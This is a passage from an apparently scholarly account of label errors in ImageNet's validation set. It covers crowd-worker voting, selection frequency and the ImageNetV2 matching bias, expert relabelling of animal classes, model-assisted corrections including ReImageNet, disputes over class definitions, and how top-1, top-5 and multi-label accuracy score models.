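To measure the voting's accuracy, Deng and colleagues sampled 80 synsets from different depths of the mammal and vehicle branches and had a separate group of people check the photographs. On average, 99.7% of a synset's photographs were correctly labeled. Russakovsky and colleagues expected similar accuracy in the contest's photographs because the procedure had not changed. They checked 1,500 test photographs by hand and found five errors, also 99.7% accuracy.

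Five errors in 1,500 are consistent with a true error rate of about 0.1% to 0.8%, so the checkers could not have missed a large problem through chance alone. The figure still depends on whether they could recognise a wrong label.

There is good reason to doubt that workers could spot wrong labels. Russakovsky and colleagues also found about five wrong labels among the 1,500 test photographs that annotator A1 labeled, so these were probably the same photographs. A1 often confused similar kinds, and someone who can't tell two snakes apart won't notice when a photograph of one is labeled as the other.

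Deng and colleagues don't mention any specialists among their checkers. If the checkers knew no more than the workers and judged the same labels, their agreement with the workers mainly shows that different people give the same answer.

The figure also counts a label as correct if the object is anywhere in the photograph. It can't show whether another label would have fitted better, because nobody asked the workers about other labels.

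### Choosing instead of confirming

Tsipras and colleagues compared the confirmation question with a task in which workers chose among several labels. They used 10,000 validation photographs, ten from each class. Untrained workers can't choose from 1,000 classes, so the researchers first made a short list for each photograph. They combined the top five predictions from each of ten models with the original label, which gave about 14 different labels per photograph.

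Nine workers then answered the confirmation question for each label, and each label had its own page. To test the workers' attention, each page also included at least five photographs from that class. Tsipras and colleagues threw out about a tenth of the completed pages because the worker had missed most of these test photographs, either on that page or repeatedly on others.

Workers accepted another label at least as often as the original for nearly 40% of the photographs, and at least half as often for more than 70%. Some of these extra labels named other objects in the picture, but many did not. Workers sometimes accepted as many as ten classes even for a photograph of a single object.

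For the choice task, Tsipras and colleagues cut each list to at most about six labels. They kept the original label and those that at least half of the workers had accepted. They also favoured labels far from the original in the WordNet tree, since these probably named a different object. They skipped about a third of the photographs, mostly because the original label had far more votes than any other.

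A new set of workers saw each remaining photograph next to its short list of labels. They picked one label for each distinct object, guessing if they were unsure, and then said which object was the main one. They chose far fewer labels per object than workers had confirmed before, partly because each worker could give an object only one label. But nine workers could still have chosen nine different labels, and they disagreed much less than the confirmation votes would suggest. Much of the earlier confusion therefore came from asking workers to confirm a label, rather than from their inability to tell the labels apart.

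According to the workers, 2,156 of the 10,000 photographs contained objects from two or more classes. In 650 of these, or 30%, most workers chose a main object that did not match the original label. For example, photographs labeled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often show a soldier in full dress, and workers considered "military uniform" the main label. They agreed that the helmet was there, so "pickelhaube" is correct under ImageNet's confirmation question, which did not require workers to say what a photograph mainly showed.

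Over the whole sample, the workers' main label matched the original label about 80% of the time, even though the original was always on the short list. The 650 photographs account for only about a third of the mismatches. In most of the other mismatches, workers apparently saw one object and preferred a different name for it.

These workers were not experts either, so the remaining 20% is not an error rate for ImageNet. If a photograph shows a Norfolk terrier and most workers choose "Norwich terrier", the original label is right and the majority is wrong. The experiment can show that people would not have chosen a label on their own, but it often can't show whether the label is correct.

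For 150 of the 10,000 photographs, no worker accepted the original label. Tsipras and colleagues call these "possibly mislabeled", and some may just show things the workers didn't recognize. But 1.5% is five times the error rate implied by the 99.7% figure, and these workers were the kind least likely to notice a wrong species.

Tsipras and colleagues also asked workers to confirm or reject the models' first guesses. Workers accepted the best models' guesses almost as often as the original labels. By 2020, then, asking ordinary people to confirm labels could barely distinguish a label that had passed ImageNet's checks from a good model's guess.

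### Selection frequency

ImageNet keeps only the result of each vote, so a photograph that every worker accepted has the same kind of label as one that barely passed. To measure this difference, Recht and colleagues introduced selection frequency in 2019. It is the share of workers who say that a label applies to a photograph. If seven out of ten workers accept "throne" for a photograph, its selection frequency for "throne" is 0.7.

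ImageNetV2 is a set of new photographs on which models scored much lower than on the original validation set. Its creators built it using selection frequency, the share of workers who confirmed that a photograph matched its label. About ten workers judged each new candidate, on pages that also contained original validation photographs. The original photographs had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so workers did not confirm the label nearly three times in ten, even though those labels had passed ImageNet's vote.

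Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new set, each with ten photographs per class. One matches the selection frequencies of the original photographs, another includes only photographs with a frequency of at least 0.7, and the third includes the ten with the highest frequencies in each class. *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids* (2022) summarises these differences and tests a classifier on all three.

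"ImageNetV2" usually refers to the matched version. If 40% of the original goldfish photographs had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, Recht and colleagues picked four of the ten new goldfish photographs from the same range. The two sets should then have been equally easy to recognise, which made the drop in accuracy puzzling.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of what share of people would accept a label. They compare the problem to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of trick coins that always land heads. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads each time, roughly one in a thousand. These fair coins have the same record as the trick coins, but about half of their next ten flips will be tails.

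In the same way, let *s* be the share of all workers who would accept a photograph's label, and *ŝ* the share of the ten who did. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible *s*, given the observed *ŝ*, is proportional to

*p*(*s*) × *p*(*ŝ* | *s*)

The factor *p*(*ŝ* | *s*) describes the chance variation in scores and is the same for any photograph. The factor *p*(*s*) describes the pool the photograph came from. Most new candidates were raw search results with low values of *s*, whereas the original photographs had already passed a vote. A score of 0.75 was therefore more likely to be too high for a raw candidate and too low for an original photograph.

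Engstrom and colleagues worked out the size of the effect in a simplified model, where two numbers α and β set the shape of the candidates' distribution. With *n* workers per photograph, the matched set behaves like a mixture in which a share

(α + β) / (*n* + α + β)

comes straight from the unfiltered candidates. If α and β are both 2, that share is 29% with ten workers, 44% with five and 9% with 40. It never reaches zero, however many workers vote.

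They then collected new votes for both sets, with 40 workers for each photograph:

| Measurement | Original photographs | ImageNetV2 (matched) |
|---|---|---|
| Recht and colleagues, about 10 workers | 71% | 73% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, 40 workers | 85.2% | 80.7% |

The new photographs were harder than the originals, although they had seemed slightly easier. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that the accuracy gap shrank from 11.7 percentage points to 3.6, give or take 1.5. When they repeated the matching with only five of the ten votes from Recht and colleagues' own data, the gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noisy votes were the cause.

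Most of the drop therefore came from photographs whose labels people are less likely to accept. A difference of a few votes in the filtering can change a model's score more than years of work on the model can.

The 2009 voting rule seems to have avoided this bias. Its probabilities came from a random sample of the candidates it was used on, so they already allowed for most candidates being bad. But the bias could affect Tsipras and colleagues' results. The original labels had already passed a vote and the competing labels had not, so a low new count for an original label is more likely to be bad luck. Tsipras and colleagues repeated the analysis with five workers instead of nine, which should have made any bias worse, and the results hardly changed.

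The table also shows that selection frequency depends on who votes. Engstrom and colleagues asked the same question as Recht and colleagues, but they screened their workers and changed the mix of pictures on each page, and the average for original photographs was 14 points higher. Using more workers or better ones makes the measurement more precise, but it still measures how readily people accept a label. A photograph of a pet ferret probably has a high selection frequency for "black-footed ferret", a different species.

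### Animals that need a specialist

Kisel and colleagues had an expert relabel the validation photographs of four classes from the weasel family. Only 73 of the 200 labels were correct:

| Class | Correct labels | What many of the other photographs show |
|---|---|---|
| weasel | 44% | polecats (16%), domestic ferrets (10%), minks, otters and badgers (6% each) |
| mink | 68% | animals that are too unclear to identify (30%) |
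| polecat | 32% | domestic ferrets (40%) |
| black-footed ferret | 2% | domestic ferrets (80%) |

The percentages don't all mean the same thing. Almost none of the photographs labeled "mink" clearly show another animal, but the expert couldn't be sure about nearly a third of them because the animal was too far away or its identifying features weren't visible. A worker who confirmed the label on these photographs may well have been right.

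The result for "weasel" depends on the definition. The expert used a narrower one than WordNet's gloss, which also fits minks, polecats and ferrets. Workers who read the gloss and accepted those animals were following their instructions, and by that definition at least 76% of the labels would be correct.

No definition makes the black-footed ferret labels correct, though, and polecats are hard to identify even for specialists. The domestic ferret descends from the European polecat, and the two can interbreed. Polecats tend to be more muscular, with darker fur and a clearer white mask on the face. A worker on Mechanical Turk could hardly have known this, and nothing in the question indicated that it mattered.

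Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, did the same for every wild animal in ImageNet-1k. They recruited 20 experts, all with at least graduate-level education in the field they judged, to check all 13,450 validation photographs from 269 classes. For most groups of animals, two or three experts judged the photographs independently. The majority view decided, and a tie counted in favour of the original label.

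The experts judged 12.3% of the labels to be wrong. The rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles. In 16 classes, at least half of the photographs had the wrong label, including "rock crab" and "tailed frog" (96% each) and "night snake" (82%). Errors were more common in classes for a single species (15.5%) than in classes for a group of species (9.2%), but a broader class was no guarantee. The wrong photographs often followed a pattern:

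| Class | Wrong labels | What the wrong photographs mostly show |
|---|---|---|
| kit fox | 92% | young foxes of other species |
| goldfinch | 90% | American goldfinches, a different species from the European one the class refers to |
| centipede | 60% | millipedes and furry caterpillars |
| leaf beetle | 52% | other beetles sitting on leaves |
| crane (the bird) | 22% | herons and egrets |

The mistakes about kit foxes, goldfinches and leaf beetles seem to be mistakes about words. A young fox is called a kit, Americans use "goldfinch" for their own species, and someone who doesn't know that "leaf beetle" refers to one family could apply it to a ladybug on a leaf. The search engine found pictures that matched the words, and workers who read the same words confirmed them. The gloss and the Wikipedia link should have prevented this, but evidently didn't. Some of the pictures belong in other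 ImageNet-1k classes, which include "ladybug" and "American egret".

The wrong labels for centipedes and cranes more likely came from workers misidentifying the animals. The photographer may have made the same mistake in the caption, in which case both the caption and the worker's confirmation were amateur guesses.

These results are hard to reconcile with the 99.7% figure. The wrong labels come to about 1,650 photographs, or 3.3% of the whole validation set, so at most 96.7% of the set can be correctly labelled. Wild animals make up 27% of the classes, so a random sample of 1,500 test photographs should include about 400 photographs of wild animals, about 50 of them mislabelled. Russakovsky and colleagues found only five errors of any kind in a sample of that size. The validation and test photographs were split at random from one collection, so the difference almost certainly comes from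 what the checkers could recognise.

With such labels, a model that correctly recognised a pet ferret would lose a point for not answering "black-footed ferret", while a model trained on similarly mislabelled photographs could gain the point by repeating the error.

Even experts can't settle every label, because some depend on what ImageNet's designers meant by a class name. The experts found 11.5% of the classes unclear and 11.9% overlapping with another class. One of them wrote at length about "cricket". Katydids are not crickets in the narrow sense, but people in Britain call them bush-crickets, so an entomologist who recognizes a katydid still can't tell whether it belongs in the class.

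### Was this the price of scale?

Russakovsky and colleagues knew that most of the remaining errors were in very similar classes, such as species of bird. They called this a necessary trade-off, because labeling so many photographs on a reasonable budget meant relying on non-experts.

For the full collection, the costs support using crowd workers rather than experts. Luccioni and Rolnick paid their experts nearly $10,000, or about 74 cents per photograph. At that rate, checking the 52 million candidates of 2009 would have cost close to $39 million. Tsipras and colleagues paid nine Mechanical Turk workers a total of about four cents for each pairing of a photograph and a label. Most candidates were also bad in ways that anyone could see, so rejecting them didn't require an expert.

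The ImageNet team could have had crowd workers remove the obviously wrong photographs and experts check what was left in the validation set, where errors distort the scores. Checking all 50,000 validation photographs would have cost about $37,000 at the rate Luccioni and Rolnick paid. They spent less than $10,000 checking the photographs of wild animals. Where the experts rejected nearly a whole class, the team would also have had to find new photographs, which might have been hard for an endangered species of ferret.

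Experts can also be willing to label images for free. *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists* (Van Horn, Branson and colleagues, 2015) describes NABirds, a collection of 48,562 photographs of North American birds in 555 categories, built with the help of bird enthusiasts and specialists. These volunteers were significantly more accurate than workers on Mechanical Turk. Bird experts also examined ImageNet and estimated that at least 4% of its bird labels were wrong. Seven years later, Luccioni and Rolnick arrived at 7%. Enthusiasts are easy to find for birds or airplanes, but presumably not for most of WordNet's 80,000 noun synsets.

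The strongest argument for cheap labels is Van Horn and colleagues' finding that labelling errors in the training set raise a model's test error only slightly if there are enough photographs. They also found that measuring how well a model makes fine distinctions requires a test set that experts have checked. Cheap labels were therefore a good choice for ImageNet-1k's 1.28 million training photographs, but not for the 50,000 photographs on which researchers report accuracy.

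Asking workers a better question might have helped at little extra cost. Tsipras and colleagues got their short lists from models trained on ImageNet itself, so the ImageNet team could not have done the same in 2009. But WordNet already listed each synset's neighbours, so a page about the Lhasa could have shown pictures of the Shih-Tzu and the Tibetan terrier, and included a "can't tell" button.

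Russakovsky and colleagues made a similar point when they advised other researchers that tasks for workers "need to be exceptionally well-designed". They wrote that whenever a question was ambiguous, workers found the ambiguity and accuracy suffered. The ambiguity in the confirmation question was harder to notice, because workers who had different animals in mind could all answer yes.

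## Correcting the labels and rewriting the definitions

ImageNet's workers said yes or no to one class at a time. Correcting their labels requires considering the other 999 classes too, and asking about every class for each of the 50,000 validation photographs would take 50 million answers. Since 2020, several teams have reduced the number of questions by using models to suggest classes that a photograph might show, which people then judge.

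### Checking what models suggest

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, collected the top prediction of each of 72 models for 20,000 validation photographs and another 20,683 from ImageNetV2. Three of the researchers spent three months marking all 182,597 different predictions as right or wrong. They accepted more than one label for 18.2% of the validation photographs, and these had 2.3 correct labels on average. In a photograph labelled "picket fence", for example, the fence is behind a groom, a suit, a bow tie and a gown, which all have their own classes.

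The team wrote a 400-page guide to telling similar classes apart and consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience about the hardest breeds. But they wrote the guide after the first round of judgments, and Vasudevan and colleagues found that some of the labels contradict it.

In the same year, Beyer and colleagues used models and crowd workers to check the labels across the whole validation set. They began with 19 models, whose predictions gave an average of 13 candidate classes per photograph. Five computer vision experts labelled 256 photographs, and the team used their labels to choose six models whose predictions still included 97% of the experts' labels. This reduced the average to 7.4 candidates per photograph. For 25,111 photographs, all the models' predictions matched the original label, so the team kept it without human review. Five crowd workers reviewed each of the other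 24,889. They saw up to eight classes at once and answered "yes" or "no" for each if they were 95% sure, and "maybe" otherwise.

A statistical method then estimated how often each worker made mistakes and weighted the answers accordingly. For animals, the team counted the original label as a sixth worker's vote because they believed it reflected some knowledge from expert websites. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs and none for the other 3,163. In a follow-up check, the new labels had far fewer faults than the originals for most classes, but were only about as good for animals that are hard to tell apart.

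Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to decide which photographs people should check. A neural network first gives every class a probability for each photograph. By comparing these probabilities with the labels, the algorithm estimates *Q*(*i*, *j*), the share of photographs that have label *i* but really belong to class *j*. A label is correct when *i* and *j* are the same, so the estimated share of wrong labels is

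1 − Σ *Q*(*i*, *i*)

The algorithm then ranks the photographs by how far the original label's probability falls below that of the most likely other class. It flags photographs from the top of the ranking until it reaches the estimated share.

On the validation set it flagged 5,440 photographs. Five workers judged whether each one showed the original class, the algorithm's preferred class, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted 2,916 errors, or 5.83% of the validation set. In 1,428 of these, most workers saw only the algorithm's class. In 293 most saw neither class, and in 598 no answer won a majority. The remaining 597 are odd to count as errors, because most workers saw both classes and the original label was therefore right. Without them the rate is 4.6%. (Kisel and colleagues' papers put this study's error rate at about 20%, which doesn't match its own figures.)

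Both procedures can miss a mistake that models have learned from ImageNet's training photographs, such as labeling a pet ferret a "black-footed ferret". If the models' predictions match the wrong label, Beyer and colleagues' procedure never shows the photograph to a person, and Northcutt and colleagues' algorithm does not flag it.

Vasudevan and colleagues used a newer, more accurate model to look for labels that Shankar and colleagues had missed. On the same 20,000 photographs, the model made 676 guesses that the corrected labels counted as wrong. Nobody had judged 221 of them, because no earlier model had made the same guess. A panel of five researchers voted on these, and when the vote was split, the minority could argue its case. For 140 of the 221, the panel decided that the guess was right or that the existing label was wrong. It then reviewed the remaining 536 guesses and changed or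 withdrew the verdict on 158 of them.

Some of these decisions took research. For a yellow car with no taxi sign, the panel recognised a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis and found the same model of car with the same style of number plate. A second model then made 198 new guesses, and the panel found that 92 were right or exposed a problem with the label. A list of correct labels that depends on models' guesses therefore stays incomplete, because each new model can guess something that nobody has checked.

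The table compares these corrections with ReImageNet, the 2026 relabelling described in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. The column for rejected labels includes photographs left with no label.

| Correction | Source of candidate labels | Judges | Validation photographs covered | Original label rejected | Several labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues | First guesses of 72 models | Three of the researchers | 20,000 | 4.5% | 18.2% |
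| Beyer and colleagues | Six models and the original label | Five crowd workers per photograph | 50,000, of which people saw 24,889 | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Northcutt and colleagues | The original label and one alternative | Five crowd workers per photograph | 5,440 flagged by an algorithm | 4.6% of all 50,000 | 11.0% of those flagged |
| Vasudevan and colleagues | Disputed guesses of one model, then a second | Five of the researchers | 676 of Shankar and colleagues' 20,000, then more for the second model | no overall figure | no overall figure |
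| ReImageNet | Any of the 1,000 classes, with suggestions from two models | Seven trained annotators | 50,000 | 12.1% | 33.3% |

The 1.28 million training photographs are too many for this kind of review. Kisel and colleagues describe how, in 2021, Yun and colleagues used a neural network to relabel the training set without human judges, giving each photograph several labels and recording where each one applied. Beyer and colleagues instead trained a model on nine-tenths of the training photographs, used it to label the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had covered the whole set. They then deleted every photograph whose original label the model didn't predict, about 10% of the set.

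### Why the corrections disagree

In 2024, Kisel and colleagues compared four sets of corrections, including the one by Tsipras and colleagues, whose workers chose labels from short lists. Of the validation photographs, 57.2% had been reviewed in more than one study. The studies disagreed on about two in five of these and agreed completely on the rest, which made up 33% of the whole set. The label they agreed on matched the original nearly 94% of the time.

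This test is strict because two studies disagree if one adds "desk" to a photograph of a monitor and the other doesn't, even though both accept the original label. Northcutt and colleagues had required three of their five workers to agree, but Kisel and colleagues required all five, which probably lowered the agreement between studies further.

But the studies disagree about how often the original label is wrong. Beyer and colleagues rejected it more than three times as often as Shankar and colleagues did. Excluding the photographs with no label widens the gap to 9.7% against 2.3%.

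Kisel and colleagues attribute the disagreements to differences in how each study read the class definitions and handled doubtful cases. For example, Shankar and colleagues accepted both labels when a photograph showed a shore that could belong to a lake or a sea. Beyer and colleagues' workers had to be 95% sure before they answered "yes", so they could have answered "maybe" to both labels and left such a photograph with no label.

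The judges also learned what a class meant in different ways. Shankar and colleagues researched each class and took "tusker" to mean any animal with visible tusks, including warthogs. Northcutt and colleagues showed their workers example photographs that a model had matched to the class with high confidence. Vasudevan and colleagues looked through all the validation photographs in a class and used them to set its boundaries, even if this contradicted the gloss. Greater care would not have removed these differences, because the judges would still have been applying different definitions.

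### Starting again from the photographs

ReImageNet, published in August 2026, is an attempt to settle the definitions before anyone labels a photograph. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* describes how the team recruited and trained seven annotators aged 16 to 50, including geology specialists, dog enthusiasts and car buffs. They practised on classes chosen for their difficulty, such as "reflex camera", which doesn't include every camera. Anyone who fell short got feedback and more practice.

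The team divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups so that one person would see easily confused classes together. It first grouped classes that share a parent in WordNet, but many of those groups made little sense, so the team revised them by hand. The final groups have between one and 59 classes, with a median of seven. The largest contains birds, which the team could not split as neatly as it had split dogs into terriers, hounds and retrievers. Where possible, annotators received groups on subjects they knew.

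Before labelling anything, an annotator looked through the photographs in each class, consulted sources such as Wikipedia and the wildlife site iNaturalist, and wrote a definition to fit the photographs. ImageNet had originally done the reverse, choosing photographs to fit existing definitions. Some classes, such as "tennis ball", needed only a brief definition. If a class name was misleading, the annotators and researchers agreed on a solution in a group chat. They preferred renaming a class to discarding its photographs.

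The annotators then drew a box around each object and chose its class. One model suggested up to five boxes, and OpenCLIP suggested 20 classes with example photographs of each. Annotators could ignore these suggestions and pick any class, mark an object "not sure", or say that the photograph showed none of the 1,000 classes. Occasionally the team gave several annotators the same two or three classes without telling them, and compared the results.

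The team had expected that earlier research on ImageNet's faults would be enough to write fixed instructions. But the annotators kept finding cases that the instructions didn't cover, such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. The team added tags for toys, drawings and reflections so that these objects could keep their class and users could still tell them apart from ordinary examples.

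The team also found objects that were recognisable only after zooming in, such as a minivan in a photograph of a balloon, so it limited the labels to objects that stand out at first sight. According to the paper, these include at least everything a person notices within five seconds.

The team is now checking the labels a second time with the finished instructions, and it has replaced the original suggestions with ones from multimodal large language models, which can read images as well as text. This change followed a 2026 experiment in which Kisel and colleagues took photographs where GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels and showed annotators the competing answers without saying where each came from. In about half of the cases, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. The result shows that trained people who have studied the classes still make mistakes that a model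 can help them find. It doesn't mean that half of the new labels were wrong, because the experiment used the most disputed photographs.

### Where the 12% comes from

ReImageNet's labels divide the validation set like this:

| New labels | Photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One label, the same as the original | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several labels, including the original | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One label, different from the original | 2,763 | 5.5% |
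| Several labels, none of them the original | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No ImageNet-1k class in the photograph | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last three rows add up to 6,036 photographs, the 12% whose original labels *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* calls incorrect. The second and fourth rows add up to 16,666 photographs with more than one label, or 33.3% of the total. About half of those have exactly two labels, and 970 have six or more.

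The 33.3% is far above the 2020 figures of 14.9% and 18.2%, mainly because the annotators at first tried to label everything. The team also automatically added the broader of two overlapping classes. The share of photographs with several labels therefore depends on how closely people look and how they treat overlapping classes.

The 12% is compatible with the ImageNet team's finding that 99.7% of labels were correct, because the earlier checkers judged only whether a photograph contained an object that fitted its one label. ReImageNet's annotators judged which of the 1,000 classes fitted the objects that stood out. One validation photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, which non-experts can hardly tell from the viper. A checker asked only whether the photograph showed the viper would probably have said yes. The ReImageNet team traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist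 in Utah, far from the Sahara, and changed the label.

An inconspicuous object can also satisfy the first question and fail the second. Some labels may fit the gloss the earlier checkers used but not the definition ReImageNet's annotators wrote.

Many labels of wild animals are simply wrong, whichever question is asked, and ReImageNet may have missed some of them. An earlier version of its labels, in Kisel and colleagues' 2026 paper, covered 625 classes and left out most of the animals that need an expert to identify. The annotators rejected 13.8% of the original labels in those classes. The rate for the full set is 12.1%, so if the results for the first 625 classes changed little, the annotators rejected about 9% in the other 375, which include most of the animals left out earlier. Specialists had rejected 12.3% of the labels in the 269 classes of wild animals. The two groups of classes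 don't match exactly, but ReImageNet's lower rate suggests that the annotators accepted some wrong species, or that their new definitions made some wrong labels correct.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* acknowledges several weaknesses besides the annotators' shared European background. The models' suggestions may have nudged the annotators towards certain labels, even though the annotators didn't know which model had made each suggestion. The annotators also differed in which objects they noticed and where they drew the boxes.

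The new labels cover only the validation set, and the definitions may not fit the training set because they are based on the validation photographs. Those photographs date from 2012 or earlier, so some no longer show what an object typically looks like. The paper also warns that a cleaner test could give people too much confidence in its results.

### Who decides what a class means

All of these corrections need some authority on what each class name means. Kisel and colleagues ask who should have the final say if WordNet isn't precise enough, and suggest ChatGPT, Wikipedia or GBIF, a database of species. The answer can change whether a label is right:

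| Photograph and its label | WordNet's gloss | Common usage | Biology | Definition based on the validation photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A kayak, "canoe" | right | wrong for many people | – | right |
| A pair of sunglasses, "sunglass" | wrong | probably right | – | right |
| A mink, "weasel" | right | right in American English, wrong in British | depends on which group "weasel" refers to | unclear, as the photographs are mixed |
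| A pet ferret, "black-footed ferret" | wrong | wrong | wrong | right, if the class gets a new name |

The best argument for the gloss is that it existed before anyone collected ImageNet's photographs. ImageNet's workers saw it, and anyone can still look it up, so a researcher can't adjust it to make the labels look better. But many glosses are too vague to separate neighbouring classes, and Princeton no longer updates them. Kisel and colleagues would like WordNet and ImageNet to develop together. That would help with words whose meaning has changed, such as "notebook", but old scores would then refer to classes that had since changed.

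Labels based on common usage match what most people will expect from a model. This works well for sunglasses but less well for words that people use in more than one way. Kisel and colleagues say that "tiger cat" more often means a small wild cat than a striped house cat, but the ImageNet class is for the house cat. They found that the meaning of "weasel" depends on the country. They also asked three chatbots whether WordNet's definitions of "tabby" and "tiger cat" overlap, and got a yes from each. Chatbots can help find such ambiguities, but they can't determine which meaning ImageNet's classes should have.

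For animals and plants, biology is the obvious authority. A pet ferret shouldn't be labeled a black-footed ferret just because most people can't tell them apart. But biologists don't always agree. Shankar and colleagues mention tiger beetles, which many entomologists, but not all, classify as ground beetles, and report similar disputes about monkeys and wolves. Mixed-breed dogs may be impossible to classify from a picture. Kisel and colleagues also warn that an expert may understand a word differently from the public. And biology doesn't help define most of the 590 classes of objects.

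Vasudevan et al. and the ReImageNet team rely mainly on the photographs to define the classes, which makes sense for an existing test. The validation photographs for "canoe" all show kayaks, so changing the definition makes clear what the class tests and keeps the photographs in use.

However, defining a class by its photographs can make wrong labels count as correct. If most of the photographs labelled "black-footed ferret" show pet ferrets, a definition based on them would make most of the labels correct and leave ImageNet without a class for the endangered species. It is also unclear how to define a class as mixed as "tiger cat" this way. Most of the training photographs labelled "canoe" do show canoes, so a definition that fits the validation set can be wrong for the photographs a model learned from.

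For scoring models on the existing photographs, the photographs are still the best guide to what a class means, as long as its new name describes what they show. But when a class is named after a species, a biologist can check whether the photographs show that species, and it would be better to replace the wrong ones, as Kisel and colleagues recommend for the black-footed ferret.

A new collection could instead define its classes by visible features, as Giunchiglia and colleagues propose. Their method adapts faceted classification, which the librarian S. R. Ranganathan developed for organising books. The feature that sets a class apart has to be one a viewer can check, so the metal rod inside a guitar's neck would not qualify.

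To test this, Giunchiglia and colleagues had two groups of eight people sort the same 450 photographs into their nine categories of musical instrument. One group received the names of the categories and the other a visible feature for each. Three of the eight people given the name "koto" put no photographs in that category, while the other five put 39 to 47 in it. Everyone given the description "with 13 strings" used the category, though their totals ranged from 16 to 53. When the researchers then asked this second group what the instrument was called, only one person wrote "koto". The others wrote "zither", "biwa" or a description, or said they didn't know.

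Averaged over the categories, the spread in people's totals was about 29% smaller with features than with names. Giunchiglia and colleagues report 39%, but their figures for the individual categories don't support that. Similar totals are only weak evidence of agreement, because two people can each put 40 photographs in a category without choosing the same 40.

The results still suggest that people can recognise a class without knowing its name, which would help with many of ImageNet's rarer words. But strings are unusually easy to count, whereas polecats and pet ferrets differ by degree, and a photograph taken from behind can hide the feature that defines a class. Someone also has to decide which features matter. Giunchiglia and colleagues accept that this choice depends on the collection's purpose, and say of any such scheme that "no claim of universality can be made".

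## Scoring a model when several labels are right

Corrections often add labels to a photograph while keeping the original. A picture labelled "desk" may gain "monitor" and "computer mouse", but top-1 accuracy still counts only "desk" as correct.

The contest's organisers allowed five guesses per photograph because some photographs show several objects. They had recorded only one object for each photograph, so they couldn't tell whether "monitor" was also correct for a photograph of a desk, and they didn't penalise the extra guesses.

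### What five guesses forgive

Under the top-5 rule, a model's extra guesses don't have to name other objects in the picture. Tsipras and colleagues measured how often they do, using photographs for which a model's first guess missed the original label but one of its next four matched it. They checked whether workers had identified the first guess and the original label as two different objects in the photograph. For the more recent models, this was true of only about 20% of the photographs.

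EfficientNet-B7, the most accurate model they tested, had a top-1 accuracy of 84.6% and a top-5 accuracy of 97.0%. If the 20% applies to it, only about 2.5 of the 12.4 points gained from the extra guesses come from other objects. The rest include harmless confusions between near-synonyms and real mistakes, such as taking a violin for a cello.

Even five guesses can be too few, because 970 photographs have six or more labels in ReImageNet. A model could correctly name five objects in any of them and still miss the original label.

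### Counting any valid label

The alternative, multi-label accuracy, allows the model one guess and accepts any valid label. Beyer and colleagues call it ReaL accuracy when they calculate it with their own labels. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* also uses multi-label accuracy, but leaves out photographs that show none of the 1,000 classes and treats near-synonym classes as interchangeable.

For photograph *i*, let *p*(*i*) be the model's first guess and *V*(*i*) the set of valid labels. Adding every class that is equivalent to one already in *V*(*i*) gives a larger set, *V*⁺(*i*). If "notebook" is a valid label, for example, "laptop" joins it. Then

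accuracy = (1 / *n*) × Σ [*p*(*i*) ∈ *V*⁺(*i*)]

The sum runs over the *n* photographs that have at least one valid label, and the bracketed term equals 1 if the guess is in the set and 0 if it isn't.

Here is the calculation for five invented photographs. ImageNet-1k has no class for chinchillas.

| Photograph | Original label | Valid labels | First guess | Rank of original label | Top-1 | Top-5 | Multi-label |
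|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot | teapot | teapot | teapot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Desk with a monitor and mouse | desk | desk, monitor, computer mouse | monitor | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Portable computer | notebook | notebook, and so also laptop | laptop | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Violin | violin | violin | cello | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chinchilla | hamster | none | hamster | 1 | 1 | 1 | left out |
| **Score** | | | | | 2/5 = 40% | 5/5 = 100% | 3/4 = 75% |

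Top-1 accuracy counts "hamster" as correct for a chinchilla and "monitor" as wrong, even though the monitor is in the image. Top-5 accuracy does not penalize the one clear mistake the model could have avoided.

The two adjustments also affect the multi-label score. Without the merging of near-synonyms, it would be 2/4, or 50%. In their March 2026 test of 625 classes, Kisel and colleagues counted any guess as correct if a photograph had no valid label. That rule would make the score here 4/5, or 80%. Multi-label accuracies from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

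### Were the gains of the 2010s real?

Tsipras and colleagues compared models' top-1 accuracy on photographs with one object and photographs with several. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower on photographs with several objects, for weak and strong models alike. The gap practically disappeared when they accepted the label of any object in the picture. The models had often labeled an object other than the one ImageNet's creators had searched for when collecting the picture.

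If every model lost the same number of points in this way, the original labels would still show progress accurately. Beyer and colleagues found that this had stopped being true:

| | Accuracy on the original labels | Accuracy on Beyer and colleagues' labels |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 56.4% | 62.9% |
| ResNet-152 (2015) | 78.2% | 84.8% |
| Noisy Student (2019) | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| The original labels, treated as guesses | 100% | 90.0% |

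From AlexNet to ResNet-152, accuracy rose by 22 points on both the original and the new labels. From ResNet-152 to Noisy Student, it rose by 10 points on the original labels but by less than 6 on the new ones. Beyer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fitted straight lines to the scores of all their models. Each extra point on the original labels went with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but with 0.51 among the stronger half.

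The later gains were about half as large as they looked. Much of the difference came from models getting better at choosing the original label when several were right.

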